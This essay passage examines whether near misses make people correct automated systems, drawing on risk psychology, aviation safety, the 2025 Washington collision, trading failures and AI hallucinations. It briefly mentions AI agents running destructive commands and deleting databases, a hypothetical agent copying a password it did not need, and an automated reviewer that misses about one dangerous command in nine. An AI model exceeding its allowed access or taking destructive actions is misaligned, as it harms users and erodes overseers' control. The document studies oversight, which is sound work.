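In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The mission succeeded in one version of the story, failed in another, and escaped failure by luck in a third. According to their 2011 Harvard Business Review article with Peter Madsen, a design flaw in the lucky version caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft could keep sending data because the sun happened to be in the right place. In the failed version, the same flaw ruined the mission because the sun was in the wrong place.

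Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one. Only the manager whose mission failed got significantly different ratings, although the lucky manager had made the same mistake.

Dillon and Tinsley then looked at people's own decisions. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive it through a dust storm, which had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms. According to the 2011 article, three quarters of those participants chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

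Dillon and Tinsley found that learning from experience did not fully explain why people chose to drive. People who knew about the earlier storms might have concluded that the rover was tougher than its designers thought, but they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A few successes are also weak evidence of toughness, because if the 40% chance of failure in each storm is right, a rover still has a 36% chance of surviving two in a row.

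In *Warning, or False Alarm* (2015), the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman is more sympathetic to people who find near misses reassuring. He points out that safety professionals usually know roughly how many near misses there are for each accident, so to them more near misses mean more danger. Most other people don't know that ratio. If workers have "almost exploded the tank" hundreds of times and it has never exploded, they can reasonably conclude that the tank is hard to explode.

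This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because near misses also show how often people are in danger. Suppose a company believes that its agent attempts a destructive command once a year and that one such command in ten would do lasting damage, so it expects lasting damage about once a decade. It then searches its logs and finds 20 destructive commands in the past year, all harmless by luck.

The company can reasonably lower its estimate of one in ten, but it should probably still be more worried than it was before it looked. To go on expecting damage only once a decade, it would have to lower the estimate to one in 200, and 20 lucky escapes are far too few to justify that. Even if the true figure were one in 20, the company would have a 36% chance of getting through all 20 commands unharmed.

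A near miss that reassures people can be worse than no warning, because they may then take the risk more often. If an action has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% for someone who takes it ten times and 26% for someone who feels safe enough to take it 30 times. The earlier formula for near misses and disasters understates the danger when people respond like the rover's operators, because it is based on the assumption that an ignored near miss leaves the danger unchanged.

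### "We coped" and "we almost failed"

The same near miss can also alarm people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger next time and took more risk, but this effect went away when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

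When a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, people can conclude either that they coped or that they almost failed. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the near miss "resilient" in the first case and "vulnerable" in the second. Details about the harm that nearly occurred encourage the second conclusion. Dillon thinks these details affect how bad people expect a disaster to be more than how likely they think it is.

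Whether near misses will restore oversight depends largely on whether people who hear about one become more careful than people who don't. Sandman reads the research as showing that people who think "we almost failed" take about as many precautions as people who never heard about a near miss. On this reading, describing a near miss as a near failure keeps people from becoming careless but does not make them more careful than they were before.

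Sandman makes an exception for near misses that are especially vivid and frightening. In 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died, yet the public treated it as a serious accident. But the nuclear industry concluded that its safeguards had worked.

A programmer whose automated reviewer blocks a dangerous command is likely to see this as a success, with some justification, since the reviewer was built to do that. But in Anthropic's experiment with hired testers, the reviewer stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, so about one got through for every eight it stopped. A programmer who has seen eight dangerous commands blocked should therefore suspect that the agent has already run another one.

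Coding tools could help by telling users what a blocked command would have done and how often such commands get through. Users who are told only that the reviewer has stopped a command may feel protected. The danger would be much easier to picture if the message said that the command would have erased 40,000 customers' orders and that one such command in nine gets through. If Sandman is right, though, even this message might only stop the user from relaxing further.

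### After a machine makes a visible mistake

People respond much more strongly when a machine gets something plainly wrong. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports five studies in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

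People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even though it forecast better than they did. Betting on the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model and a human make forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

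They also judged the model more harshly than themselves. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human's mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human's mistakes were larger.

These findings are consistent with the research on near misses, because in both cases people judged by the outcome. A wrong forecast is a small failure that gets scored, whereas the rover came through its storms undamaged. If people respond to AI agents in the same way, a deleted database will make them much more cautious than a deletion that the system blocked at the last second.

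This loss of trust is also different from better oversight. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose between the model and the human, so nobody could use the model and check its work. Most of those who abandoned the model ended up with worse forecasts. They could at least make their own forecasts, whereas a company may be unable to stop using an agent if its staff no longer know how to do the agent's job.

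A laboratory in Berlin has studied a task much closer to supervising agents. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 88 engineering students look after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and offered to repair it. The students could accept the diagnosis or first check it against the instrument readings.

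The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of the students. It then gave every student either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one at the end of the session. Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, nine (20%) accepted this wrong diagnosis, compared with two (5%) of the 44 who had.

In the longer sessions, the students who had seen an early failure checked 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it got diagnoses right, but they kept checking. This suggests that small failures can make people more careful even after they trust the system again.

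The benefit may not last, however. Splitting the students by how long they worked with the aid gives a less encouraging picture:

| Correct diagnoses before the final mistake | Accepted the wrong diagnosis, no earlier failure | Accepted the wrong diagnosis, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the difference came from the shorter sessions. With so few students in each group, this could easily be due to chance, and Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of session length. But 20 correct diagnoses is far fewer than the hundreds of harmless commands a programmer may approve in a week.

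People can also check information without taking it in. Five of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of the five could not correctly recall them. A company that counted how often its staff opened an agent's logs could therefore overestimate how well they were supervising it.

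These results are consistent with earlier work by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), who found that operators checked an aid's advice more thoroughly if they had seen it fail during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared this experience with a warning alone. They told all 24 students that the alarm might miss some faults, but exposed only half to missed faults during training.

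The first time the alarm missed a fault after training, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced a failure during training. The next time, only 22% of the warning-only group overlooked the fault. Experiencing one failure on the job had helped them nearly as much as the training had helped the others, while the warning had had little effect.

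But the students who had experienced missed alarms learned only about the alarm. They were no more likely than the others to check the aid's diagnoses, and about three quarters of each group accepted a false one. Bahner and colleagues conclude that people treat the parts of a system separately, so trainees should experience failures of each main function. With only about a dozen students in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable. If the pattern holds for AI agents, a developer who has lost a database will check deletions closely but may still accept a change that leaves customers' passwords exposed.

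In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent people from relying too much on automated advice, and that both experts and beginners do so. The Berlin experiments are consistent with this, since seeing the aid fail reduced the problem but some students still accepted bad advice afterwards.

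Language models pose an extra difficulty because their mistakes are often hard to see. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations generally made people rely more on the model, whether it was right or wrong, and fluent explanations often gave them no reason to look for mistakes. People relied less on wrong answers when the model's explanation contradicted itself. But the experiment only examined doubts within a single answer, and someone who catches one mistake may still trust the model's next answer.

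### How aviation collects its close calls

An organisation can't learn from a near miss it never hears about. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly at that point. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

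The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a national system for reporting such events. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has run the system for the FAA. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports. NASA's analysts sometimes call to ask for details, then remove anything that would identify the person. They add reports to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them.

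The FAA normally does not punish someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

Through NASA's reporting system, a close call at one airline can now become a warning to all of them. This solves the problem that led to the deaths on the TWA flight. But NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard. And because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous or that crews have become more willing to report.

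Deciding which reports matter is also difficult. Madsen, quoted in The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety*, says that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights, and that very few of these errors lead to an accident. These errors are too common for an airline to treat each one as an emergency.

Better measurement does not always help. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a month of tracking data from four airports. No two aircraft collided on the taxiways, but some came within three seconds of a possible collision:

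| Airport | Encounters between aircraft | Within three seconds of collision | Rate per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8 |
| New York JFK | 148,883 | 8 | 5 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30 |

Atlanta had by far the most close calls, but Memphis had the highest rate. Even the rates don't show which airport was most likely to have a collision. Controllers and pilots at a busy airport might have avoided collisions only by luck, or they might have become very good at moving aircraft close together. Each airport had only five to 21 events, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

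### What airlines and rocket makers learned from

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007 to investigate whether airlines become safer after near misses. Its statistical method compares each airline with itself at different times, so lasting differences between airlines, such as one having always been better run, cannot explain the results.

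Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses with no clear sign of serious danger. The researchers studied events that included cockpit display faults, false alarms, taxiway congestion and a crew member becoming incapacitated, according to The Daily Universe.

According to Georgetown University, airlines learned from a near miss if it belonged to a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents before. They therefore failed to learn from near misses that might have warned them of a new kind of disaster.

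Some of an airline's improvement after its own accident may be chance, because accidents tend to happen in unusually bad years, and a more ordinary year is likely to follow even if nobody learns anything. But chance would not explain why airlines also improved after accidents at other companies. Some of the improvement may have come from regulators who ordered changes after a crash, and if so, it is misleading to say that the airlines learned by themselves.

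The crash of Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 shows how an airline can miss the less obvious warnings. In March 2000, its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway in Burbank, California. The plane ran off the end, broke through a fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Similar approaches had ended safely before, and Madsen and colleagues treat the crash as an example of the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA.

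Research on rockets also suggests that people learn most from failures they cannot explain away. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Vinit Desai studied organisations that launch satellites and other spacecraft into orbit. They found that failed launches improved an organisation's later performance more than successful ones did, and that organisations forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned. A rocket that reaches orbit with a damaged part is recorded as a success, so the problem is easier to overlook than an explosion.

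Management can make these ambiguous events easier or harder to recognise. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia, quoted in BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, blamed NASA's safety climate for the agency's failure to treat falling foam as a near miss. NASA had conflicting goals of cost, schedule and safety, and "Safety lost out." The companies that sell AI agents, and many that use them, face a similar conflict whenever a slower, safer setting loses them customers.

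### The collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport (NTSB, 2026), killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026), it was the deadliest American aviation disaster since 2001 and followed more than a decade of warning signs.

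The National Transportation Safety Board, which also investigated Uber's crash in Tempe, quickly found that there had been many warnings. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial planes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of those cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically, or about once every two weeks.

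Records going back to 2011 also showed that, at least once a month, an airliner's pilots received a collision-avoidance alert to climb or descend because of a nearby helicopter. At one point on the helicopter route, a helicopter flying as high as the rules allowed could pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane.

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concludes that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time. The FAA also did not act on recommendations from local air traffic controllers and helicopter operators, who had raised concerns about known areas of conflict.

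The first of the six steps that Gnoni and Saleh describe worked very well, as people and machines recorded thousands of events. The failure came at the next steps, when somebody had to pick out the important events, find the cause and make a change. An AI company that logs everything its agents do could fail in the same way.

Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that the board also blamed the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other, a practice that kept traffic moving efficiently. Before January 2025, the practice could have seemed safe because more than 15,000 close encounters in just over three years had ended without a collision.

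One crash does not show that organisations usually ignore near misses. Sandman warns that investigators who look for earlier warnings after an accident almost always find some, but nobody catalogues the near misses that no accident followed. A fair test would compare this airport with others that had as many close encounters, including some that changed their routes and some that were only lucky. Hindsight cannot fully explain this case, however, because controllers and helicopter operators had asked for changes before anyone died.

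The FAA moved much faster after the collision. It soon restricted helicopter flights near the airport, and in March 2025 it permanently closed the section of the helicopter route closest to the runways. The data supporting the closure had been available for years.

Even after 67 deaths, the response was incomplete. Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB* that the board made 33 recommendations to the FAA and by September 2026 had judged 11 of the agency's responses unacceptable. One of those responses concerned whether to require equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. In October, the Army published its own account of what had gone wrong and recommended numerous changes, according to ABC News' *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (2026).

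Close calls have continued too. *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter* (Skores, 2026) treats that incident as a sign of continuing problems in air traffic control. *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, warned of continuing risks at the Washington airport and called for stronger safety oversight.

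### How much of this applies to AI agents

The Berlin experiments resemble the supervision of AI agents most closely, because the students had to decide whether to accept an automated system's advice and could check it first. The results suggest that people check more after experiencing a failure themselves, at least for a few hours and for the same kind of failure. But Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such habits normally develop over months or years, which a laboratory cannot reproduce. The students also had detailed training in how to check the system's advice, while many people who use coding agents have had no such training.

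The hurricane and rover experiments are further from everyday work with agents. Most participants made decisions about imaginary dangers and had little to lose if they chose badly. A developer whose own database was nearly erased might be much more frightened than someone reading about a storm. The experiments also looked at individuals, and Dillon says researchers still need to study groups in which one member thinks "we coped" and another thinks "we almost failed". Companies can face that situation when a security team and a product team discuss the same incident.

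Whether a near miss leads to change also depends on how quickly someone can act. Grigorev owned the system that his agent wiped, so he could decide on his own to keep backups elsewhere. At the Washington airport, the controllers and helicopter operators who saw the danger could not move the route. A large company that uses agents is more like the airport, because an engineer who sees an agent do something alarming may have no authority over the permissions that allowed it.

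The airline study is the best evidence about organisations, but airlines are unusually well placed to learn from near misses. Madsen told The Daily Universe that they pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. They have decades of accident records, strict regulators, and crews who can report their own mistakes without losing their licences. If airlines learn only from the near misses that look dangerous, companies that use AI agents will probably not do better without similar arrangements. Software can record everything an agent did, though, so investigators may find it easier to reconstruct an event than they would after a close call between two aircraft.

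Agents have already deleted databases, so people know and fear that kind of failure, and the airline study suggests that companies may well learn from another near miss of that kind. But no AI system has yet caused the permanent loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues or Cotra describe. A near miss for that outcome would not resemble any past disaster, and it might do no visible damage. For example, an agent might copy a password it did not need and never use it. Airlines failed to learn from similar near misses, which showed no sign of serious danger. People might still respond to an event as frightening as Three Mile Island, but the agents' developers might conclude, as the nuclear industry did, that their safeguards had worked.

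## Automated trading errors and the rules that followed

Trading is the oldest large case of people delegating decisions to machines that act too fast for anyone to approve each one. By 2010, a trading program could place more than 1,000 orders a second. These programs followed fixed instructions and were much simpler than today's AI agents, but the firms running them also had to oversee something they couldn't watch step by step. Trading errors usually cost somebody money within minutes, so it is harder than in aviation to dispute that something went wrong.

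### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. Two regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote the regulators' account and analyze the trading records themselves.

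Markets were already nervous about European debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or the speed of the sale.

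High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first and later sold contracts too. Their trading added to the volume, and the company's program responded by selling more. It would aim to sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 changed hands, and 7,200 after a minute in which 80,000 did, even while the price was collapsing. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

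The company had made a sale this large within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On May 6 it sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes, more than ten times as fast.

By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen 5.1% and had hardly any buyers left. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

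Some individual stocks kept falling. So many traders had withdrawn that orders could reach "stub quotes", prices far from the market that dealers post only because they are required to quote a price, according to a passage from the regulators reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010). Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. At the worst point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points and the market had lost about $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

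This was an accident for investors who sold at absurd prices, but arguably a near miss for the financial system, because prices recovered before the panic could do lasting damage. The pause probably helped, though one event can't prove it, and the price might have been about to recover anyway.

People disagreed about the cause. In a survey that June, over 80% of American investment advisers mainly blamed overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading, and some critics wanted to ban such trading. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had made the crash worse but not caused it. They recommended more short pauses in trading, and regulators mostly chose pauses too.

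### Pauses, price limits and automatic checks

On June 10, five weeks after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved the first rule, which paused trading in any of a set of large stocks if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. A year later, the pauses covered all stocks listed on the national exchanges.

The pauses were flawed because they began only after somebody had traded at an extreme price. Within a week of the launch, a mistaken order for shares in the Washington Post Company triggered one. In 2012, the SEC approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down", which stops trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $100 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price doesn't move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

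The SEC also changed the rules for halting the whole market. The old halts had been triggered only once since 1988, and not on the day of the flash crash, according to Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*. Under the new rules, the thresholds are one-day falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, replacing falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. Regulators had made a change, noticed where it fell short and revised it within three years, which often doesn't happen after a near miss.

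Another rule originated before the crash. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks. Estimates of the share of American stock trading done through this "naked access" ranged from 10% to 38%. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, compared it to lending your car to a friend who has no licence (SEC, 2010).

The SEC proposed to end the practice in January 2010, more than three months before the flash crash. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) lists some of the smaller errors that worried the agency. In September 2008, many mistaken orders from one firm briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93%. A year later, the broker Southwest Securities announced a $6.3 million quarterly loss after a firm that traded through it had far exceeded its credit limits. In January 2010, mistaken trades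 sent shares in the chip designer Rambus down about 35%, and exchanges cancelled the trades.

These errors are good evidence that small failures can lead to correction before a large one. The evidence would be stronger if the SEC had adopted the final rule before the flash crash in May made the danger obvious, rather than in November. But the final rule differed little from the original proposal, which came before the crash.

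The market access rule requires brokers to check every order automatically before it reaches the market and reject any that look mistaken or would take a customer or the broker past a preset financial limit. The SEC gave an example to show why checking afterwards is too late. If a faulty program placed 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

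The rule also reduced the competitive pressure to drop checks. The broker Wedbush told the SEC that if every order had to pass certain checks, nobody could gain speed by skipping them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, had to comply with the rule from July 2011. On August 1, 2012, it ran up a loss of more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

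Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled an order, and did not test whether the feature still worked. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, and reused the setting that had switched on Power Peg.

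The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg on all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work.

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when orders for early trading began triggering automatic emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

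After the market opened, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept trading long after it had filled them, making four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

Senior staff saw the positions piling up in one account as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit might have stopped the trading almost at once. Knight's main monitoring tool produced no automatic alerts and didn't show the limits, so someone had to watch the screen and remember what the limits were.

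Knight also had no clear instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to find the problem while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule. The router lacked adequate checks on the orders leaving it, and Knight had no automatic control to stop trading when the whole firm passed a financial limit. Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied, but it had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

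Knight also had an earlier, smaller loss to learn from. In October 2011, a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a line to a checklist. It didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too, and ten months after the first loss, one of them lost about 60 times as much. The SEC criticised Knight for making only changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

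Seward & Kissel reports that this was the first case the SEC brought under the rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle it, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The fine was much smaller than the loss, which fits Hanson's view that owners mostly pay for their own systems' mistakes. But Knight already had that financial incentive to prevent errors in 2011, and made only a narrow repair. Knight's orders also moved the prices of dozens of stocks, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have.

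### A rule for exchanges

The SEC proposed its next rule in March 2013, after Knight's loss and problems with the stock market debuts of Facebook and the exchange operator BATS, according to Mondaq. It adopted the rule, Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), in November 2014. The organisations covered include stock exchanges, large alternative trading venues, clearing agencies and the companies that publish market prices (Regulation Tomorrow, 2014).

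These organisations have to report system problems to the SEC and take corrective action when their systems fail, according to Orrick's *SEC Adopts New Rules to Strengthen Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014). They also have to tell their members, so a failure at one exchange can become a warning to the firms that use it. Aviation's reporting system does something similar, but it relies on voluntary reports.

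Knight's failure helped bring about the regulation, but the SEC declined to extend it to brokers in general. A broker like Knight would be covered only if it also ran a large trading venue. That limit excluded most brokers, although the market access rule still applied to them.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes what happened next.

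The trader checked the order's value in a field that normally showed the right total. But a data feed was down and the software had used a price of −1, so the field showed −58 million, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign.

The software then displayed 711 warnings in a single box, with only 18 visible at a time. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden, without scrolling down to read the rest. A second box showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The approval prompts were easy to click through, as they are for many users of coding agents.

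Automatic controls stopped most of the order:

| Stage | Value of the orders |
|---|---|
| The trader's intended sale | $58 million |
| The order as the trader entered it | $444 billion |
| Left after limits the trader couldn't override | $196 billion |
| Left after the trading system rejected seven orders | $189 billion |
| Left after further checks suspended 242 orders | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

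The people responsible for monitoring the orders did much worse. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As European markets fell, the covering team phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why. Another team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts, and that team didn't email about the problem until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The trader had noticed the mistake on a different screen and cancelled them about 14 minutes after the first ones began to trade, but Citigroup still lost $48 million.

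Citigroup's New York desk had operated under a firm limit on the total value of such orders since May 2013. That limit would have blocked the whole order, but Citigroup did not introduce it on the London desk until 11 days after the error.

Citigroup had received earlier warnings, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. In May 2018, Citigroup lost $2.7 million when it completed only one side of a paired trade. In November 2020, a trader clicked past a warning about a pricing fault and later explained that the same pop-up appeared often. In May 2021, a faulty system generated more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. An outside exchange spotted the orders, but Citigroup's monitors missed them because a software bug had disabled the control that should have raised the alarm.

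Citigroup's auditors had also reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring how often traders overrode warnings, including in the system that later let the $444 billion order through. They wrote that mistaken orders could disrupt the market. The regulator repeatedly criticised the firm's controls.

Citigroup responded to these warnings. It fixed the cause of the 2021 fault within two days, and the regulator acknowledged that the firm had dealt with a significant majority of the problems its internal reviewers had found. But Citigroup didn't make the change that would have mattered most in 2022.

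In May 2024, the two British regulators fined Citigroup a combined £61.6 million, according to Mondo Visione's *The UK Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) Fines Citigroup Global Markets Limited (CGML)* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024). BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) reports that Germany's regulator fined Citigroup's European arm nearly €13 million the same month for inadequate controls on algorithmic trading.

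### Whether the rules made later errors smaller

Citigroup lost about a tenth as much as Knight, even though its mistaken order was far larger. The rules may be part of the reason, since they require firms to have automatic limits, and such limits blocked or suspended about 94% of Citigroup's order.

But two errors can't establish a trend, especially when they happened at different firms under different regulators. Knight's program was broken and traded at full speed, while Citigroup's worked as designed and spread its sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice the mistake. If the trader had chosen to sell faster, the loss might have been much larger.

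Exchanges publish records of trades they cancel as mistakes, so researchers could compare the number per million orders before and after each rule. They would have to allow for changes in what counts as a mistake. A fall in both the number and the value of cancelled trades would be much better evidence that the rules worked than a comparison of two famous failures.

Automatic limits also need maintenance. In March 2020, when Covid was making prices unusually volatile, Citigroup loosened a control that suspended orders after a sharp price move, raising the threshold from 5% to 15%. The change may have been sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed it for two years, so more of the mistaken order got through.

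### What AI agents have in common with trading

Trading firms never went back to having people approve every order. This could support the view that delegation will continue, since regulators responded to failures of automation by requiring more automation. But people still set the limits in advance and can halt trading in a stock or a whole market, and in some ways they have more power to stop the system than when they approved each order. This arrangement is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect for AI.

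The firms' own responses give more support to the pessimistic view that near misses don't lead to adequate correction. Knight and Citigroup both had smaller errors before their large ones, and both made fixes that were too narrow. Regulators made the broader corrections, usually after somebody had lost a lot of money. If AI follows the same pattern, near misses inside a company won't be enough to fix the problem unless somebody outside it can see them and require changes.

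Problems with automated trading are also unusually easy to correct. Losses show up quickly, a five-minute pause does little harm, and exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades. The SEC can require every American broker to use the same check. Nobody has comparable authority over all the companies that use AI agents, and an agent that leaks a password may cause no visible loss for months.

AI agents that trade already fall under some of these rules. The Financial Conduct Authority's definition of algorithmic trading covers programs that decide the details of orders with little or no human involvement. The SEC's checks apply to a broker's orders whatever software produced them. These checks should stop an AI agent from placing a $444 billion order by mistake.

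Limits on individual agents would protect the market much less if hundreds of agents built on the same model all sold at once, each within its own limit. Market-wide pauses would be the main protection left. If the five-second pause in 2010 worked, it was because buyers came back when trading resumed. They might not come back if most of them were copies of the agent that was selling.

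## AI hallucinations in court filings and reports, and the response to them

A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that an AI system presents as fact. When a lawyer's brief cites an invented case, the other side and the judge can look it up, and they often find the mistake before it affects a ruling. Court filings are one of the easiest places to see whether small failures lead people to check AI systems more carefully.

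These filings count as near misses if the outcome to avoid is a judge deciding a dispute based on law that does not exist. But they have already harmed any client whose lawyer lost the court's trust as a result.

### Why language models invent sources

A language model first learns to imitate a huge body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) shows that this training alone leads to errors, even if everything in the text is true. Errors are likely on facts that, unlike spelling, follow no pattern a model can learn, such as people's birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will probably get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Citations to obscure court cases are similar, because nobody can work out a case's volume and page number from its name.

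Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly scores an average of 0.1 points if it guesses and zero if it answers "I don't know". If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would score −0.8 on average.

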